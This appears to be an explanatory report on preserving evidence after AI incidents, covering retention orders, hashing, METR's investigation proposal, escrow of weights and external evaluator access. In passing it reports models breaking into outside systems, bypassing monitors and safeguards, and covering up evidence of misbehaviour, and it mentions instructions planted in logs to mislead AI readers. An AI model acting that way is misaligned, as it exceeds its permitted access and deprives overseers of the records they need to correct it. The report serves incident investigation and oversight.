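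Courts can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that complying broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to save new chats ended that September. Courts later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Those chats may be enough to study how often a model reproduces news articles, but an investigator who needs to know what output one injured person received would need that person's chat intact.

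Hashes partly solve this, since a company can delete a conversation and keep its hash. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned in draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025 that a hash of personal data may still count as personal data. Someone who can guess the original can confirm it by hashing the guess and comparing the two hashes. Adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. Once the company deletes both the entry and its random number, the hash reveals nothing useful about the person, and the rest of the log can still be checked against the root that an outsider holds.

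## Preserving evidence after an AI incident

A lawsuit or a regulator's retention order usually arrives days or weeks after an AI incident. By then the company may have deleted logs, edited the prompt and replaced the model, often for good reasons. What an investigator can establish later depends heavily on what somebody copied in the first few hours and who may examine the copies.

### What each level of access allows

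Dehghantanha and Homayoun organise AI forensics around what the investigator can get hold of:

| Access | Evidence | What the investigator can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, checkpoints, training data and settings | Whether the fault was in the model, and which training data probably caused it | How to explain approximate methods to a court |
| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, document store and tool calls, but no weights | How the system reached the harmful action, and whether a planted instruction or document could have led to it | What in the model caused the behaviour |
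| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and their timing | That the system behaves harmfully, and in what situations | Whether the fault is in the model or its inputs |

Investigators often have mixed access to the evidence, such as the weights without the training data. At every level of access, the work has four stages. In *collection*, investigators copy the evidence they can reach, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. In *preservation*, they hash files that stay the same, such as weights, and take dated snapshots of things that keep changing, such as a document store. In *analysis*, they test possible causes, and in *reporting*, they state how confident they are in each finding.

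In the paper's hypothetical case of the financial assistant, the firm has grey-box access. It tests a suspicious entry in the document store and finds that the entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. It also finds that the policy checks ran as configured.

The firm's final report gives the outwardly observed behaviour only low confidence because the model has since changed, but that grade seems too low. If the firm and a client both saved the message recommending the product, a later update doesn't make it less certain that the message was sent. The update only prevents anyone from testing how often the old model would have sent it.

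These grades also measure access, not independence. The provider has the best access, but it may want to blame a data supplier instead of its own checks. A regulator should rely on the provider's finding only if someone else can repeat the analysis with weights and data whose hashes an outsider already held.

Full access doesn't guarantee an answer either. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its own training for the source of the biased reasoning Claude Mythos 5 had shown in one incident, but could not identify a single root cause.

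Dehghantanha and Homayoun leave several problems unsolved. The most important is what they call *model version attestation*, a dated and verifiable link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without it, an investigator who can't see inside the model may be testing a different one from the one that caused the harm. They may also have to study a *surrogate*, a model built to imitate the real one, and there is no agreed way to state how uncertain the results are. There is also no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider, and nobody has yet evaluated the proposed workflow on a set of real investigations.

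### METR's questions about motive and training

In its proposal *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, METR starts with the questions an investigation should answer, then works out what access the investigation needs. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do when it has the chance, as opposed to what it can do. METR's *Updates* page dates the proposal to 28 July 2026.

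The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes questions about the behaviour and questions about its cause. The first group covers which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The second covers whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

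The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in got only part of the access that METR recommends:

| Access METR recommends | What the team got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with the models' written reasoning |
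| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was outside the scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data | None, for the same reason |

Redwood Research called the release of the transcripts and reasoning an excellent precedent, but transcripts can't show whether an agent would have done worse in a different situation. Testing that requires running the same weights with the same tools, so METR's hardest questions can't be answered if a company saves only transcripts.

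Reruns can also clear a model of bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that one bad action doesn't prove bad intent. Researchers who looked further into worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. For example, an agent that deletes a customer's file might have misread its instructions, and rerunning it with clearer ones would test that.

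METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with shorter ones to establish the basic facts. It wants companies to log all such incidents but investigate only the most serious in depth. Companies may have many incidents to choose from. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors or safeguards, mostly with no known harm.

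### What older standards cover

Investigators of ordinary computer crime already have established procedures for handling evidence. ISO/IEC 27037 (ISO/IEC, 2012) gives guidance on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence, and on exchanging it between jurisdictions. The European edition (ISO/IEC, 2016) lists an annex on the minimum documentation for transferring evidence. Guidance on transfers is useful for AI incidents because a cloud company, a model provider and a customer in three countries may each hold part of the record. The standard's scope ends at preservation, so following it can help show that a file is genuine but not what caused the failure.

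NIST (2006) wrote its forensics guide, SP 800-86, mainly for incident responders and system administrators, but recommends involving legal advisers and physical security staff too. NIST divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use nearly the same stages but make preservation a separate one. This makes sense for AI, because document stores, agents' memories and settings keep changing while the investigator works.

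Neither document describes AI evidence in any detail. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the main omissions are weights, checkpoints, training data, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls. An investigator could follow both documents, copy a server's disk, and still not know which system prompt the model received.

Developers, government institutes and academics who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced guidance that fills part of this gap for agents. Under the guidance, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. (Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder deliberately leaves reasoning out.) Whoever deploys the agent should make the log tamper-evident. Where several companies' agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the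 records consistent. The group also favours giving users a record of what the agent did for them. This could help investigators a lot, because a user who downloads the record has a copy the company can't edit.

### The first hours

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI agent to order medicines. Orders above €50,000 need a pharmacist's approval. At 15:10 on Tuesday 13 October 2026, a pharmacist notices that the agent has ordered ten times too much of an expensive drug. The staff should do the following:

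| Step | What the staff do | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop automatic deletion | Suspend log expiry and software updates, and ask the model's provider to do the same | Did records disappear before or after the hospital knew of the problem? |
| Copy short-lived data first | Copy the memory of the machine running the agent, then the logs, then the document store | What had the agent read before it placed the order? |
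| Record clock offsets | Compare every machine's clock with a reference clock | Did the approval come before the order? |
| Freeze versions together | Save the prompts, serving code, tool versions, settings and document store as one set, and have the provider save the weights | Which version placed the order? |
| Hash every copy | Calculate the hash as soon as each copy is complete | Did the expert examine the same files that the staff collected? |
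| Lodge the hashes outside | Send them to an independent witness the same day | Did the hospital alter the evidence afterwards? |
| Log each access | Write down who opened what, when and why, from the first copy onwards | Who could have altered it? |

Stopping deletion comes first because it is quick and everything else takes time. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes incidents in which staff used AI tools without approval. Logs begin to roll over immediately, and firewall records of connections to AI services are often gone before responders arrive. Wityak has repeatedly asked companies for logs and been told three days later that they couldn't find them or had never kept them. Companies would discover such gaps before an incident if they ran a practice exercise of the kind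 in NIST's guide.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend copying the memory of the AI chips first, then the full text given to the model, data in transit, and the host computer's memory. After those come service logs, the document store, saved records of the agent's actions, the weights, and finally the training data. Without preparation, the first three are usually already lost, so the hospital should start with the host computer's memory.

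Clock offsets can make events appear in the wrong sequence. Suppose the agent's log records a drug order at 14:02:10 and the approval system records the pharmacist's approval at 14:01:30, so the agent seems to have waited for approval. But the agent's clock was 94 seconds fast, so it placed the order at 14:00:36. The approval system's clock was 20 seconds slow, so the approval came at 14:01:50. The agent therefore ordered the drug 74 seconds before the pharmacist approved it. If an administrator corrects both clocks that evening without recording the offsets, investigators may be unable to work this out.

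The saved versions need to have run together, because a replay tests all of them at once. If the staff save the document store on Tuesday and the prompt on Thursday, and someone edits the prompt on Wednesday, a correct replay proves very little. A freeze captures only what is running at that moment, so if the provider updated the model between the order and the freeze, the staff have to ask for the earlier version by name. They can't copy a hosted model's weights, but they can ask the provider to keep them and supply their hash.

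An access log should include automated accounts as well as people. If the ordering agent can still write to the evidence folder, the hospital can't rule out that the agent changed the files. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as security-critical, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, proposes "Preserve before interpreting" as the rule for the first six hours. The post is an early proposal written to attract criticism. Xiyue points out that the lab has the fastest access to the evidence but may break this rule because it is under financial, political and competitive pressure to produce a coherent story. An early story can damage the evidence as well as the public account. If the hospital decides within an hour that the prompt was at fault,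 perhaps nobody will think to copy the document store.

### Containment and theft

The quickest way to stop an agent often destroys evidence, as when OpenAI wiped the machines that agents had compromised in July 2026. Disconnecting a machine from the network but leaving it on stops most further harm and preserves its memory. Responders can pause a virtual machine and copy its memory and disk before rebuilding it.

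This takes time, and an agent with administrator rights can keep altering files on an isolated machine until someone pauses it. With hundreds of compromised machines, responders may have to copy a few in full, take only the logs from the rest, and record which ones they wiped without copying. Xiyue also recommends pausing access to the model where possible while the lab checks whether it can reproduce the behaviour. The lab should run these checks on a copy, because each attempt on the original adds log entries and may change the agent's memory.

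Every extra copy made to preserve a valuable model's weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. If the only concern is later alteration, the company can keep the weights where they are and store their hash outside the company. But if the company deletes the weights, they can't be recovered from the hash.

*Escrow* guards against deletion. An independent firm stores an encrypted copy, which investigators can open only on agreed grounds, such as a court order. To prevent the firm from opening it alone, several parties can each hold a share of the key. Suppose the key is the number 42. The person who encrypts the copy chooses another number at random, such as 17, and calculates points on the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*:

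| Holder | *x* | Share (*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 | 59 |
| Escrow firm | 2 | 76 |
| Regulator | 3 | 93 |

That person then destroys the key. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off its value at *x* = 0, which is 42. One point isn't enough to find the key, because a line through it can have any value at *x* = 0. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

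Under these rules, the regulator and the escrow firm can open the copy without the company's consent, and many companies would object to that. If opening it required all three shares, the company could block an investigation by refusing to cooperate or by losing its share. The company might also deposit the wrong weights, so an independent expert should check that the copy reproduces a sample of logged outputs before anyone seals it. Running a large model takes specialised hardware, so investigators may still need to use the company's data centre.

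### How much log data companies throw away

Many companies discard logs long before any incident. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* reports on a Dynatrace survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large enterprises. Dynatrace sells log management software. Half of the organisations dropped or never collected an average of 86% of their logs, even after filtering. Two thirds said that managing logs cost more than it was worth. The average enterprise spent close to $2.5 million a year on logging tools.

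Dynatrace benefits if companies worry about missing logs, and the survey covered large enterprises in general, not AI developers. The percentage is also a poor measure of how useful the discarded entries were. Suppose five log entries would explain an incident and a company discards 86% of entries at random. It would lose all five about 47% of the time (0.86⁵). In practice, companies often drop whole categories that seem repetitive, so an investigator may find every error message but none of the routine tool calls that led up to the errors.

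Help Net Security also notes that the people who delete logs often have to meet a spending target and work in a different team from those who investigate incidents. Requiring cost-cutting teams to get the security team's agreement before shortening log retention would cost almost nothing to introduce, though storing the logs would still cost money.

Companies can reduce that cost by keeping some kinds of evidence longer than others. The hashes, settings and version numbers needed for a replay are small enough to keep for every request. Transcripts are larger, but at about four bytes per token, 10,000 transcripts of 2.5 million tokens each would take up about 100 GB, less than one copy of the 131 GB version of Llama 3.1. Many incidents involve the same weights, so thousands of investigations can use one preserved copy. Even a company with tens of thousands of minor incidents could therefore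 keep the basic evidence for all of them and save full environments only for the most serious incidents.

Keeping more logs has risks, because logs can contain private conversations and passwords. Someone might also plant instructions in a log to mislead an AI system that reads it, so investigators who use AI to read transcripts should not give it permission to change anything.

### Who gets to look

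Companies that worry about leaks often prefer to have investigators examine evidence on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of one such visit in the summer of 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. Both researchers were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently.

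These terms protect the company's secrets well, but an outsider can't repeat the analysis. To improve on them, the visitors could hash the files they examine and take the hashes with them. The hashes reveal almost nothing about such large files, and a court could later use them to check that the company was producing the same files.

Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to OpenAI that it had not released the logs requested after the Hugging Face break-in, and that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute. Giving a regulator full access would probably be better than publishing everything, which could expose stolen credentials, attack methods and other people's data.

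Another proposal is to have outsiders in place before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for evaluators with the same access as employees, because outsiders usually test the final checkpoint and the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do this work itself. An embedded evaluator could also watch the staff freeze a model and send its hash to a witness within the first hour, when a team brought in after the incident would still be negotiating its contract.

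Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. The arrangement is voluntary, and companies keep considerable control over what outsiders may examine and publish.

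Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal agency modelled on the NTSB. According to *'Urgency Is Real'* in Common Dreams, the agency could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in experts such as METR. To address companies' concerns, it would investigate only after clearly defined events and stay within the scope of the incident, and the law would protect certain confidential information. The agency would still arrive after the first hours, so AI companies would need a duty to preserve evidence as soon as they discovered an incident. Arnold and Llerena note that aircraft operators have a similar duty to preserve wreckage and records.
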